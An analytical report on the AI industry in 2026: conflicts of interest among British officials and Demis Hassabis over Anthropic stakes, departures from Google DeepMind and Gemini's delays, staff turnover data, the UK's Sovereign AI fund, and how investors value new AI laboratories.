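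If Hogarth had bought at the 2021 price, shares worth $10 million at the November offer price would have cost him about $8,000 to $25,000. He may have bought at another time or based his estimate on an older valuation. But because a small investment could grow this much, "it was only a small cheque" is a weak defence for anyone who kept their shares.

Selling his Anthropic stake removed Hogarth's conflict completely, so nobody has to wonder whether his staff went easy on Claude to make him richer. The British standard should be stricter, because Hogarth owed a duty to the public, while Hassabis owed his mainly to Google and its shareholders, who are free to tolerate a conflict if they think he is worth it. But Hogarth's example shows that an early Anthropic investor could sell when his job changed, and Hassabis's job changed in the same year.

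Matt Clifford's conflict came from a job at Anthropic. In September 2026 he became the company's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He had advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, and he planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds high-risk science.

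The government had already approved this arrangement. In a letter to the Commons science committee on 18 September, the science minister Chris McDonald said that officials learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford would step aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and could not use confidential information from ARIA to help the company.

Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, wrote to the AI minister that the double role created "a clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked whether the government thought any conflict could be too serious to manage by having someone step aside from decisions.

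Clifford decided on 6 September to leave ARIA and announced it the next day, so that his new job would not become a distraction. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan observes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that the facts fit both versions. The resignation alone did not satisfy Onwurah, who said "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

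McDonald's letter shows that the safeguards became stricter, although Stan's headline says they lasted five days. Clifford stayed on as chair until 6 November to allow a handover. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the government every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald promised a review of how his department manages conflicts but did not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for such measures.

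Officials judged that Clifford could do both jobs if he avoided certain decisions, but MPs objected within two days of hearing about the arrangement. ARIA funds a lot of AI research, so he would have had to step aside often, and people would still have wondered about unrecorded conversations. Hassabis's position at Google was more awkward, because an ARIA chair can sit out discussions of Anthropic, while the head of Google DeepMind can hardly avoid decisions about competing with Claude.

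Hassabis's investment in Clifford's organisation is one reason to treat Clifford's praise of him with caution, and Clifford's move is another. Clifford was the main named source in the Financial Times article, and just over ten weeks later officials learned that he was going to work for Anthropic. Nothing shows that he was already discussing a job when he spoke to the newspaper, but the article's account of Hassabis's influence needs support from people with less to gain.

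### Whether the stakes show that power is concentrated

Semafor treated the Anthropic investment as a sign of how concentrated power is at the top of the AI industry. It described a "new AI aristocracy" that includes Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI and later fought each other in court over it.

The concern about conflicts of interest has some merit. A few people who met early in their careers now lead companies that spend enormous sums on AI, and some of them have invested in each other. They can recommend one another to investors and governments, while founders without those connections have to reach them some other way. Rivals whose leaders own stakes in each other's companies may also compete a little less fiercely.

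Semafor's examples are consistent with either a powerful group or just a small profession. It counts both Amodei's respect for Hassabis and Musk's lawsuit against Altman as evidence of a tight-knit world. If friendship and hostility both support the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. Hassabis's shares gave him no control over Anthropic, and Amodei would presumably admire him without them. Google's corporate stake gives it far more reason to care about Anthropic's profits than any personal investment by Hassabis could.

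The British cases are better evidence of concentrated influence than the stake itself. Clifford went from public posts to Anthropic, and Kornaraki notes that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who appointed Hogarth, later became an adviser to the company too. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complains that British start-ups must now compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to be their champion. Darling's opinion piece is harsh in tone, but he identifies a problem that resignation doesn't solve, because Clifford kept his contacts when he gave up his post at ARIA.

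Hassabis's influence similarly does not depend on owning shares. If he sold them all, founders would still want his advice and investors would still take his calls. Ownership rules can address a financial conflict, but they do very little about the influence he has from being widely known and trusted in the industry.

### The disclosures that would settle the question

Most of the argument about conflict depends on a few facts that Hassabis and Google could publish without revealing any technical secrets:

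- **Dates.** When he bought each stake, and when he sold it if he has done so.
- **Size.** A rough range would do. Senior American officials report their investments in broad bands, which tell the public whether a holding is worth thousands or millions without giving the exact sum.
- **Approval.** Whether he told Google about each investment, who reviewed it, and whether anyone looked again after he took over Google DeepMind in 2023.
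- **Decisions.** Whether he stayed out of Google's negotiations with Anthropic and Ineffable, and who decided how to respond when his staff received offers from either company.

The record of decisions matters most for judging Hassabis's conduct. Even a small stake would look bad if he had secretly advised Google on what to pay, but a large one would be fairly harmless if other people had handled every deal with the company. Knowing when he held shares would narrow the question faster. If he sold his Anthropic shares before April 2023, he never owned part of the company while leading the work on Gemini, and only Ineffable would remain in dispute.

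## Do the departures weaken Google DeepMind?

When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, he also gave up the awkward job of deciding how hard to fight to keep researchers whom Anthropic or Ineffable wanted to hire. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over a laboratory that had just lost several of its best-known scientists and was months late with its main product. The order of events mostly suggests that the departures did not cause the delay.

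### June to August 2026

Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, announced on 18 June that he was joining OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A day or two later John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project, said he was joining Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Adler had worked on three generations of Gemini and on Google's AI coding project, and Pritzel on how Google trains its models, according to 智东西's *曝谷歌再失两员大将，Gemini核心AI研究员要跳槽Anthropic* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

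In May, Google promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July. Nolan (2026) counts three missed deadlines in all in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's best released model now trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

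*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a reorganisation to staff on 5 August. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but nobody took over the title of DeepMind chief executive.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Constantin (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that Pichai's memo mentioned only Dean and Ghemawat, although Vinyals had led Gemini alongside Dean. Google lost three of Gemini's leaders, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, in seven weeks.

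Alphabet's shares closed 3.8% lower, a loss of about $175 billion in market value, according to 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind高层变动* (2026). The loss is a poor estimate of what the four founders were worth to Google, because investors were also reacting to Hassabis's move and were already nervous about Alphabet's finances. Its spending on equipment and buildings had doubled in a year, and its quarterly free cash flow had turned negative for the first time.

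### Cause and effect

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because Google had neglected coding. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Shazeer, Jumper and Dean were all still there. Shazeer announced his move twelve days before the end of June, too late to explain much of the missed June release. The delay probably contributed to the departures, since staff said people were leaving partly out of frustration at falling behind.

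Google then recovered quickly. On 30 September it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The model scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Argon used more than twice as many output tokens per task as Astra to reach that score, and cost about a fifth more than Astra to run at its standard price.

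Four weeks later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) announced a stronger model, again for selected users at first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks it first on the overall index at launch. On coding agents, where Google had been weak in the summer, it came second, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The departures have not crippled Google DeepMind, which went from behind five or six competitors to first place in under three months. But Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before August, so Dean and Vinyals were still in charge for part of the work, and Shazeer may have shaped it too. Google has proved that it can finish a strong model without them, but not yet that it can plan one.

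### How much Hassabis's move changed

Three engineers told Nolan that the reorganisation shifted power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and many of its leaders would stay in London.

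The Information, a technology news site, wrote that the news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu already ran DeepMind day to day and Hassabis would remain its public face. It also reported talk inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini. TechRepublic's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* cites a similar view from Business Insider, that Hassabis would have more room for research while Kavukcuoglu ran the organisation and its products.

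These accounts are more compatible than they seem. One engineer said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and another said they had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people work on Gemini. Google said he was frequently in the London office. If he had little to do with Gemini's daily work, the project lost little when he stepped back. But the London staff may still have lost a founder they valued for his authority to argue with Google's leadership in Mountain View.

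### Turnover figures

The most detailed data on staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports that DeepMind hired about twelve people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1, OpenAI's 5.7 to 1 and Meta's 3 to 1.

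DeepMind is still growing, and the starting figure may be misleading because it covers the quarter of the Brain merger. If Zeki counted the Brain staff as new arrivals, that quarter's ratio was unusually high. Young companies also tend to have high ratios, since they hire quickly and few of their staff have been there long enough to want a change.

The number of DeepMind specialists in language models and multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text) was probably still rising, although Zeki also found a "net loss" in these areas. Zeki based that finding on the specialists' shares of leavers (19.2%) and joiners (15.6%). At two hires per leaver, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

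The figures for Europe, the Middle East and Africa are worse for Google. DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. The share fell partly because competitors hired more people. But if hiring in the region grew at the sector-wide rate of 23% a year, DeepMind would still have hired almost 30% fewer people in 2025–26 than three years earlier.

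DeepMind did well on an older measure of retention. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 78% of DeepMind's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to *#2 AI Labs*, a repost of the analysis. At DeepMind's rate, about 46% of any group would leave within five years. Zeki counted 29 authors on the 2021 AlphaFold 2 paper, of whom 13, or 45%, have left, almost exactly the share expected from ordinary turnover at DeepMind.

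But the comparison counts everyone equally, and Jumper is one of the 13. Zeki's data also exclude managers and executives. The figures therefore can't show whether the complaint about Google's losses is right, because that complaint is mostly about a few leaders.

### Rivals and start-ups

Although start-ups get much of the publicity, Zeki found that 60% of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before August 2026 went to three large competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. New companies can account for at most the other 40%, which also includes people who went to Microsoft, universities and other employers.

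The difference matters because Google often buys shares in companies its staff start but usually gets nothing when they join a competitor. Anthropic is a large exception, since Google owns shares in it.

| Who left | Where they went | Does Google own a share? |
|---|---|---|
| David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence | Yes |
| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Discovery Loop | Yes, through Alphabet |
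| John Jumper, Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | Anthropic | Yes |
| Noam Shazeer | OpenAI | None known |

SignalFire also reported that DeepMind lost almost eleven people to Anthropic for each one it gained from there. The ratio exaggerates Anthropic's appeal, because DeepMind had far more people to lose. If one laboratory is five times the size of another and each employee is equally likely to move to the other, the smaller one will gain five people for every one it loses. Anthropic was probably the more attractive employer, but by less than eleven to one.

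### How Google can profit from people who leave

The first way is to own shares. Alphabet was a founding investor in Discovery Loop and took part in its $1.2 billion seed round, which Dean announced on 2 December in *Our Seed Round* (2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and more than 200 individuals joined it. Google also owns shares in Ineffable and Recursive.

The second is to sell computing. Google is Discovery Loop's cloud provider and supplies its computing for the first year, though it is unclear whether Discovery Loop pays cash or receives the computing as part of Google's investment. Ineffable also uses Google Cloud. AI laboratories spend so much on computing that Google can recover a good part of its investment in one by selling it computing.

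Suppose Google pays $50 million for 5% of a former employee's start-up. The start-up then spends $300 million a year on Google Cloud for three years, and Google keeps a fifth of that, or $180 million, as profit. If the start-up's value rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, Google's shares gain $200 million, ignoring dilution, which leaves Google $380 million better off in total. If losing the employee set Gemini back enough to cost Google $500 million, Google would have lost money overall. It would come out ahead if the start-up's value reached $10 billion instead.

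Alphabet takes in more than $1 billion a day, so even a short delay to an important product could cost it more than $500 million. Small stakes in start-ups give Google some compensation but seldom make up for the whole loss.

Anthropic is different because the sums are so large. If Google owned 10% of Anthropic and Anthropic were worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% rise in Anthropic's value would be worth $1.5 billion to Google, and a few excellent researchers might conceivably cause that. But Google would gain only ten cents for each dollar that Anthropic gained, so if Anthropic won customers from Gemini, the shares would cover a small part of the loss. Google does better when Anthropic's new business comes from OpenAI's customers or from people who did not use AI before.

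A third way is to hire people back. Shazeer left Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had built, and then co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back for about $2.7 billion, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) gives the price as more than $2 billion and says it also covered part of his team. He stayed less than two years, so at $2.7 billion the deal cost more than $110 million for each month he stayed. Google did get something for it, because Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in late 2025 while he was one of the project's leaders.

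### What Google still loses

When a researcher resigns, Google keeps its code, data and chips, and the researcher cannot legally take confidential documents. Researchers do take their experience, and Axios reports that its most valuable parts are judgment about which ideas to pursue, practice at running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Someone who has trained several versions of Gemini also remembers which promising ideas failed, which laboratories rarely publish.

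Dean and Ghemawat, who left for Discovery Loop, for example, built much of the software that lets Google's computers work together. Dean writes that within days of its launch the company was building its own distributed file system, version control and software for scheduling jobs across a cluster. Most start-ups would rent such things or take years to build them. Google still has the software the two men built there, but it has lost two people who know how to design its successors.

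Leaders also take colleagues with them. Vinyals joined Google 13 years ago after an email exchange with Dean, and in his farewell note he credited Dean with persuading him to leave. Discovery Loop already has 43 staff, and Silver has hired several of his old colleagues to work at Ineffable. A stake in the new company doesn't prevent this and may encourage it, because colleagues can see that Google approves.

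Google also loses time while a successor learns the project, wins the team's confidence and decides which plans to keep. Kavukcuoglu should need less time because he has been at DeepMind for 13 years, but he had to replace both of Gemini's remaining technical leads in his first week.

Hill-Smith thinks Google could do very well "even if they're not at the frontier of the model layer", because it also owns chips, data centres and products that billions of people use. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less to rely on besides their models. He is probably right about Google as a business, but falling behind on models would still be bad for DeepMind, whose job is to build them.

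### Non-competes and paid notice

DeepMind can slow its rivals by enforcing non-compete clauses, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly cannot do at home. Fortune (2025) reports that DeepMind has held some researchers to clauses of six to twelve months, during which they cannot join a rival but Google keeps paying them. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, does not enforce such clauses. English courts enforce them if the restriction is no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business.

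A year-long non-compete protects secrets fairly well. Google went from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 in less than a year, so much of what a researcher knew about the older model would be stale by the time they started a new job. But a non-compete can't make anyone productive at a job they want to leave, and it may deter people from joining. In 2025 Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a rival at the time, so he had an interest in the matter, but it's plausible that many of them were unhappy.

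Google can also choose not to enforce a clause, and has good reason not to if it wants to invest in the founder. Silver went almost straight from DeepMind to Ineffable, so either he had no such restriction, it did not cover Ineffable, or Google let him go ahead.

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government proposed limiting these clauses to three months, but it never passed the limit into law. In November 2025 the Labour government published a working paper with options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban. A three-month limit would at least halve the delays reported at DeepMind. But the 2023 proposal would not have changed paid notice periods, and a company that lost its non-competes could write longer notice into its contracts.

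### Why they say they left

Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make choices that weren't purely in its financial interest, Nolan reported on the day Dean left. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Shazeer had almost the opposite complaint in 2021, that Google was too cautious when he wanted to release a product, so it would be hard for one employer to satisfy both men.

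Founders tend to be polite in public about why they left, and Discovery Loop has a particular reason to be, because Alphabet both invests in it and supplies it. Staff who spoke to Nolan anonymously were blunter. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." DeepMind had also tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers about generative AI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, thinks these changes pushed the more research-minded people towards starting companies, often with friends.

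The same reasons apply less well to people who went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which build products under great pressure themselves. Money explains those moves better. Both companies were expected to list their shares, and employees who joined beforehand could hope for a much larger gain than Alphabet's shares were likely to offer. That attraction should fade at Anthropic now that it has listed, so if people keep leaving DeepMind for Anthropic at the same rate in 2027, the cause was probably something else.

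Some people left for ethical reasons. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June over a contract that lets the American military use Gemini on classified networks, according to Nolan. Others described 60-hour weeks and burnout. Google offered some staff large retention bonuses, which may keep people who want more money but will do little to keep someone who objects to a defence contract or wants to publish.

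### Evidence that would settle it

Retention figures by seniority would help most to answer this question. If a laboratory of 2,000 researchers loses 20 people, its turnover rises by one percentage point, whether those 20 are recent graduates or the leaders of its 20 most important projects. Google could publish the share of its August 2026 team leaders who are still there a year later, and the same figure for earlier years. It would also help to know how many of Discovery Loop's 43 staff came from Google, and how many people turned down Google's offers to stay.

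The best public test will be the first large Gemini model that Google plans and trains entirely after August 2026. The main measures are how far it trails or leads the best competing model on the day it comes out, particularly in coding, and whether Google releases it on schedule. A single poor result could be bad luck, as Gemini 3.5 Pro might have been. Two in a row, with the old leaders gone and the hiring ratio still near two to one, would be much harder to attribute to luck.

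## What Britain gains

A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind for another London company still pays tax in Britain. If the new company does well, the country may also gain a large employer. The government hopes this will happen, and in 2026 it bought shares in both Ineffable and Isomorphic. Whether Britain benefits overall depends on how many of these companies stay and who owns them once they are valuable.

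### The cluster around King's Cross

Hassabis kept DeepMind in London after the sale to Google because he thought American companies were overlooking British talent. He expected to have "the field to ourselves for about four or five years", as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*. DeepMind's success then attracted competitors. Hassabis says the big American technology companies and venture capital funds have since invested in Britain, and many have put their European head offices in London.

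Researchers in a cluster like this can change employers without moving house, although DeepMind's non-compete clauses delay some of them. Tantum Collins's start-up, for example, will be close to Google in King's Cross. Ineffable and Metis Reasoning are also in London. Cursive and Emulate are British, as is Edward Hughes's unannounced project, according to Tech.eu.

Some of the benefit goes to companies that nobody from DeepMind founded, such as Cusp.ai in Cambridge, which has recruited heavily from DeepMind and Isomorphic. Danyal Akarca, who co-founded the London software company Callosum after a Cambridge doctorate, named DeepMind's talent as one reason to build it in Britain. His statement is weaker evidence than Cusp.ai's hiring, because he made it in a government press release about the state's investment in his company, where he was unlikely to criticise Britain as a location.

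Matt Clifford and Collins both told the Financial Times how much Hassabis and DeepMind had helped founders, and both benefit if London looks like a good place to start a company. Clifford still chairs Entrepreneurs First, which his website describes as a $1.3 billion holding company. They are probably right that DeepMind made it easier to start an AI company in London, but that doesn't show how much of the resulting wealth stays in the city.

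### Where the founders and the money are

Of the 112 founders and likely founders in Evertrace's data, 70 were in the United States, 28 (25%) in Britain and three in Spain. The remaining 11 were in eight other countries. Chandler's higher figure of 33% combines Britain with the rest of Europe.

The published split does not include where the founders worked before, so it can't show a brain drain from Britain to America. Google DeepMind also employs many people in California, especially since the merger with Brain, so some of the 70 may never have worked in Britain. If half of the 112 had worked in London, at least half of that group must have gone abroad to start their companies. If only 28 had worked there, Britain may have had no net loss.

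Britain does somewhat better when measured by money raised. Isomorphic, Ineffable and Recursive had raised about 31% of the $13.7 billion total for May, and Isomorphic's November round took their share of the updated total to about 41%. However, Isomorphic raised four-fifths of the three companies' money, and Alphabet is probably its largest shareholder.

DeepMind itself is the best example of what can go wrong, because its growth in value since the 2014 sale has belonged to Google's shareholders. EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* describes a wider pattern in which many British founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size. But most of DeepMind's staff stayed, so Britain kept thousands of highly paid jobs and the people who are now starting companies.

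### How the state takes part

The UK government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million venture capital fund, on 16 April 2026. It invests alongside private funds on market terms, usually £1 million to £10 million at a time. According to the government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, companies can also get free time on state supercomputers, and those that receive investment get visa decisions within a working day. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) adds that the state will pay the legal fees of start-ups that want to become British companies.

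HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the fund in October. Sovereign AI now puts its size at more than £600 million, which presumably includes money from elsewhere. The fund will spend much of this on things other than shares. Its launch offer included £282 million for research and development, and if that came out of the original £500 million, at most £218 million was left for everything else.

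The British Business Bank, a government-owned development bank, usually invests through other funds, but it bought shares in Ineffable directly and says it paid $20 million. At a valuation of $5.1 billion, that is about 0.4% of the company. Sovereign AI has not disclosed how much it invested. If it paid £10 million, the top of its usual range, the two public bodies together own about 0.65% of Ineffable and supplied 3% of the money in the round, an amount Silver could easily have raised from other investors.

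In April, Sovereign AI gave Cursive computing time but did not buy shares in the company. Each start-up can receive up to a million hours on a GPU, a chip used to train AI, which is equivalent to running 114 chips for a year. Mistral's new data centre, with 13,800 chips, could use that much in three days. But a small company may find it very useful, and Cursive's co-founder Talfan Evans said it would let the team test ideas at scale.

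In return, some of the six companies that received computing in April gave Sovereign AI a right of first refusal, a chance to invest before they turn to others. The government did not say whether Cursive was among the companies that granted this right. If it wasn't, the public gave Cursive valuable computing without getting any financial claim on the company.

The fund has backed a wide range of British AI companies. The table lists some of its 2026 share purchases. Two of the entries come from the Cabinet Office's press releases *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) and *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

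| Company | Announced | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | April | Software that makes different AI chips work together |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April | AI that learns from experience |
| Isomorphic Labs | May | Drug design |
| Cusp.ai | July | New materials |
| OLIX | August | AI chips |
| Potential Sciences | November | AI for chemistry and medicines |
| Fractile | November | AI chips |
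| Agon | November | Autonomous defence systems |

The British Business Bank also invested in Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts that round at more than £500 million and the company's valuation at more than £5 billion. Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*, reports that Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, with the state's contribution again undisclosed. The bank had made nine AI investments in the year up to its Ineffable announcement, including one in the self-driving car company Wayve.

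### What the state gets in return

James Wise, the fund's chair, says each company "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success", according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Ministers also want jobs, tax revenue from a bigger industry, and less dependence on foreign technology. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) calls the strategy a "sovereign edge", which means concentrating on a few fields where British companies could become hard to replace.

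A stake of less than 1% brings almost no influence over a company, but the state may get better access as a customer. Under a scheme the government proposed in April, it would pay start-ups up to £5 million per project to develop technology, from a total of £96 million. The companies would own the results and could sell them to anyone, while the government would keep a right to use them.

The government does not require companies to stay in Britain. The fund had attached no conditions to prevent a company from moving abroad or selling itself to a large American one, according to replies to Freedom of Information requests by Darling's campaign group, The New Contract. His *Who owns the future?* reports the replies, along with the group's count that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were already American-owned.

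Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a law firm's briefing, argues for incentives over compulsion, which it says "rarely produces the best companies". That is probably right for Ineffable, which did not need the state's money and could have refused any conditions. The state had more bargaining power with Cursive, because free computing on that scale is hard to find. It could reasonably have asked for repayment if the company left Britain within a few years.

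Larger investments would also give the state more bargaining power. *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* (Koopman, 2026) reports a call for ministers to take bigger risks on start-ups. Travers Smith points out that Britain's main shortage is in later rounds, where companies need far more than £10 million. It adds that a planned €5 billion European fund will invest at least €100 million at a time. If Sovereign AI had put £100 million into Ineffable, it would own about 2.6% of the company, but it would have spent a fifth of its original funding on one start-up without a product.

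The fund also has a conflict-of-interest problem. Williamson (2026), in *Revealed*, reports from leaked disclosures that its recently appointed head, Suzanne Ashman, stands to profit from three start-ups the fund supports, because she backed them earlier as a venture capitalist. Governments that hire experienced investors will often face this problem. As with Hassabis, the main question is whether she stays out of decisions about those companies.

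### Four meanings of "British company"

Darling and the government can look at the same company and disagree about whether it is British, because the phrase has at least four meanings:

- **Registration.** This decides which country's company law applies and affects where the company pays tax on profits. A London start-up can "flip" by giving its shareholders shares in a new American parent company, without anyone changing desks.
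- **Staff.** The country where people work collects most of the tax on their pay, and other local employers can hire them later.
- **Shares.** The owners receive the profits if the company is sold, and large owners can influence whether it is sold.
- **Computing.** A foreign supplier, or its government, may be able to cut off access. Darling cites the American export controls that briefly took Anthropic's most capable models away from users worldwide.

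| | Ineffable | Isomorphic | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Britain | Britain | Unclear |
| Staff | London | London headquarters | London, according to Chandler |
| Shares | American funds led the 2026 round | Alphabet is probably the largest owner | Google's venture capital arm led the 2026 round |
| Computing | Google Cloud, with British state supercomputers also on offer | Presumably Google's | Unclear |

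Ineffable has a good claim to be British, even in its ownership. American funds led its funding round, but that round covered only about a fifth of the shares. Silver, his staff and earlier backers held the rest. If Silver, a professor at University College London, kept a large holding, he may well be the biggest shareholder. Later rounds will dilute his stake, and the company's heavy dependence on Google for computing is already a weak point.

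Isomorphic is registered and headquartered in Britain but probably not British-owned. The UK government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company* calls it "London-founded and headquartered", whereas The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab* emphasises Google's ownership. The government requires little connection to Britain, saying only that the companies it supports have "a meaningful presence" there. At the $50 billion valuation reported in November, £10 million would buy less than 0.03% of Isomorphic, so nearly all the public benefit has to come from jobs, tax and medicines.

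Recursive has the weakest claim to being British. Chandler calls it London-based, but its parent company may be registered elsewhere, and most of its staff may work elsewhere. Its lead investor is American.

Cursive's free computing does well on the last test. The scheme's supercomputer, identified in the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, is in Bristol. A company that outgrows its allocation will probably have to rent from an American cloud provider, as Ineffable does.

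### Figures that would show a gain

Tax on pay is likely to matter most in the early years. Companies without profits pay no corporation tax, and some can receive money from the Treasury through British research credits. If a start-up employed 100 people in London at an average salary of £200,000, income tax and national insurance, including the employer's share, would come to roughly £11 million a year. That is more than Sovereign AI usually invests in a company.

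The true gain could be much smaller. If 80 of those people came from Google DeepMind in London and Google did not replace them, Britain has only 20 extra jobs, worth about £2.2 million a year in tax. If Google did replace them, all 100 jobs are a gain. Britain's gain is therefore better measured by the total number of AI researchers working there, at Google and the start-ups combined. Zeki's data on DeepMind's falling share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa are a reason to check that total before counting each new company as a gain.

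When a start-up is sold or listed on the stock market, Britain's gain will depend mostly on how much of the company British residents own. Suppose an American company buys a start-up for $20 billion when British residents own 40% and the state owns 0.5%. The residents would receive $8 billion, and a 24% tax on their gains would raise about $1.9 billion, unless they had moved abroad first. The state would receive $100 million for its shares. Founders who stay in Britain and keep their shares could therefore bring the Treasury far more than its investment in their company does.

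Ineffable's first annual accounts should be due around August 2027, and British law requires them to include the average number of employees. They won't show how many of those people would have been working in London without Ineffable.

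## Are investors paying for research or for reputations?

Ineffable had no product, revenue or public roadmap when investors valued it at $5.1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. Investors usually check a price against a company's sales, but here they had only David Silver's record and their own guesses about the future. Silver's reputation comes from his research, so anyone paying for one is partly paying for the other. The disagreement is over how well the record he made at DeepMind, with its computers and his colleagues there, predicts what he can do at a new company.

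### The investors' case

Huang and Lin, whose firm co-led the round, call Silver "one of the very few people on earth" who could scale up reinforcement learning. This is probably true, since few researchers have run training on thousands of chips, and hardly any have done it repeatedly with results like AlphaZero's. Lightspeed adds that many of Silver's recruits had worked with him for years, and argues that researchers don't gather around speculative bets. The recruits know the work better than any investor, but they draw a salary and can find another job if the company fails, so their decision to join is weaker evidence than Lightspeed suggests.

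Investors also argue that an AI laboratory has to buy computing power before it has anything to sell. An ordinary start-up can build a cheap prototype, show it to customers and raise more money at a higher price. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), training a single frontier-sized model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Radical Ventures, which invests in many of these laboratories, estimates that computing typically takes well over half of their spending.

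This helps explain the high valuation as well as the size of the round. If Ineffable had raised $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1 billion, the new investors would have owned 52% of it. At $4 billion they got about 22%, which left most of the company to Silver, his staff and earlier backers. The price therefore partly reflects how much cash the company needed and how large a stake the founder was willing to sell.

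Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. Anthropic's valuation rose from $461 million in 2021 to $1.5 trillion at its listing. Radical expects most of the new laboratories to fall short, but thinks one success on that scale could cover the losses from a portfolio of failures. An investor who believes this can still want to buy shares in Ineffable while expecting it to fail.

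### The case that they paid for famous names

Index Ventures describes its investment in Ineffable as "the ultimate people bet" and lists Silver's nearly 300,000 citations, his Royal Society fellowship and two prizes. None of the three investors' announcements reports a result from Ineffable itself, which isn't surprising for a company about five months old. The price therefore rested on Silver's past work and his plan.

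Anthropic is also a less reassuring precedent than it looks. Ineffable's investors bought in at eleven times Anthropic's 2021 valuation, so if Ineffable became as valuable as Anthropic, they would earn about an eleventh as much per dollar, before dilution. By Radical's own figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, while the new laboratories raised about seven times that in a single year. They also have to catch much bigger rivals than any Anthropic faced in 2021.

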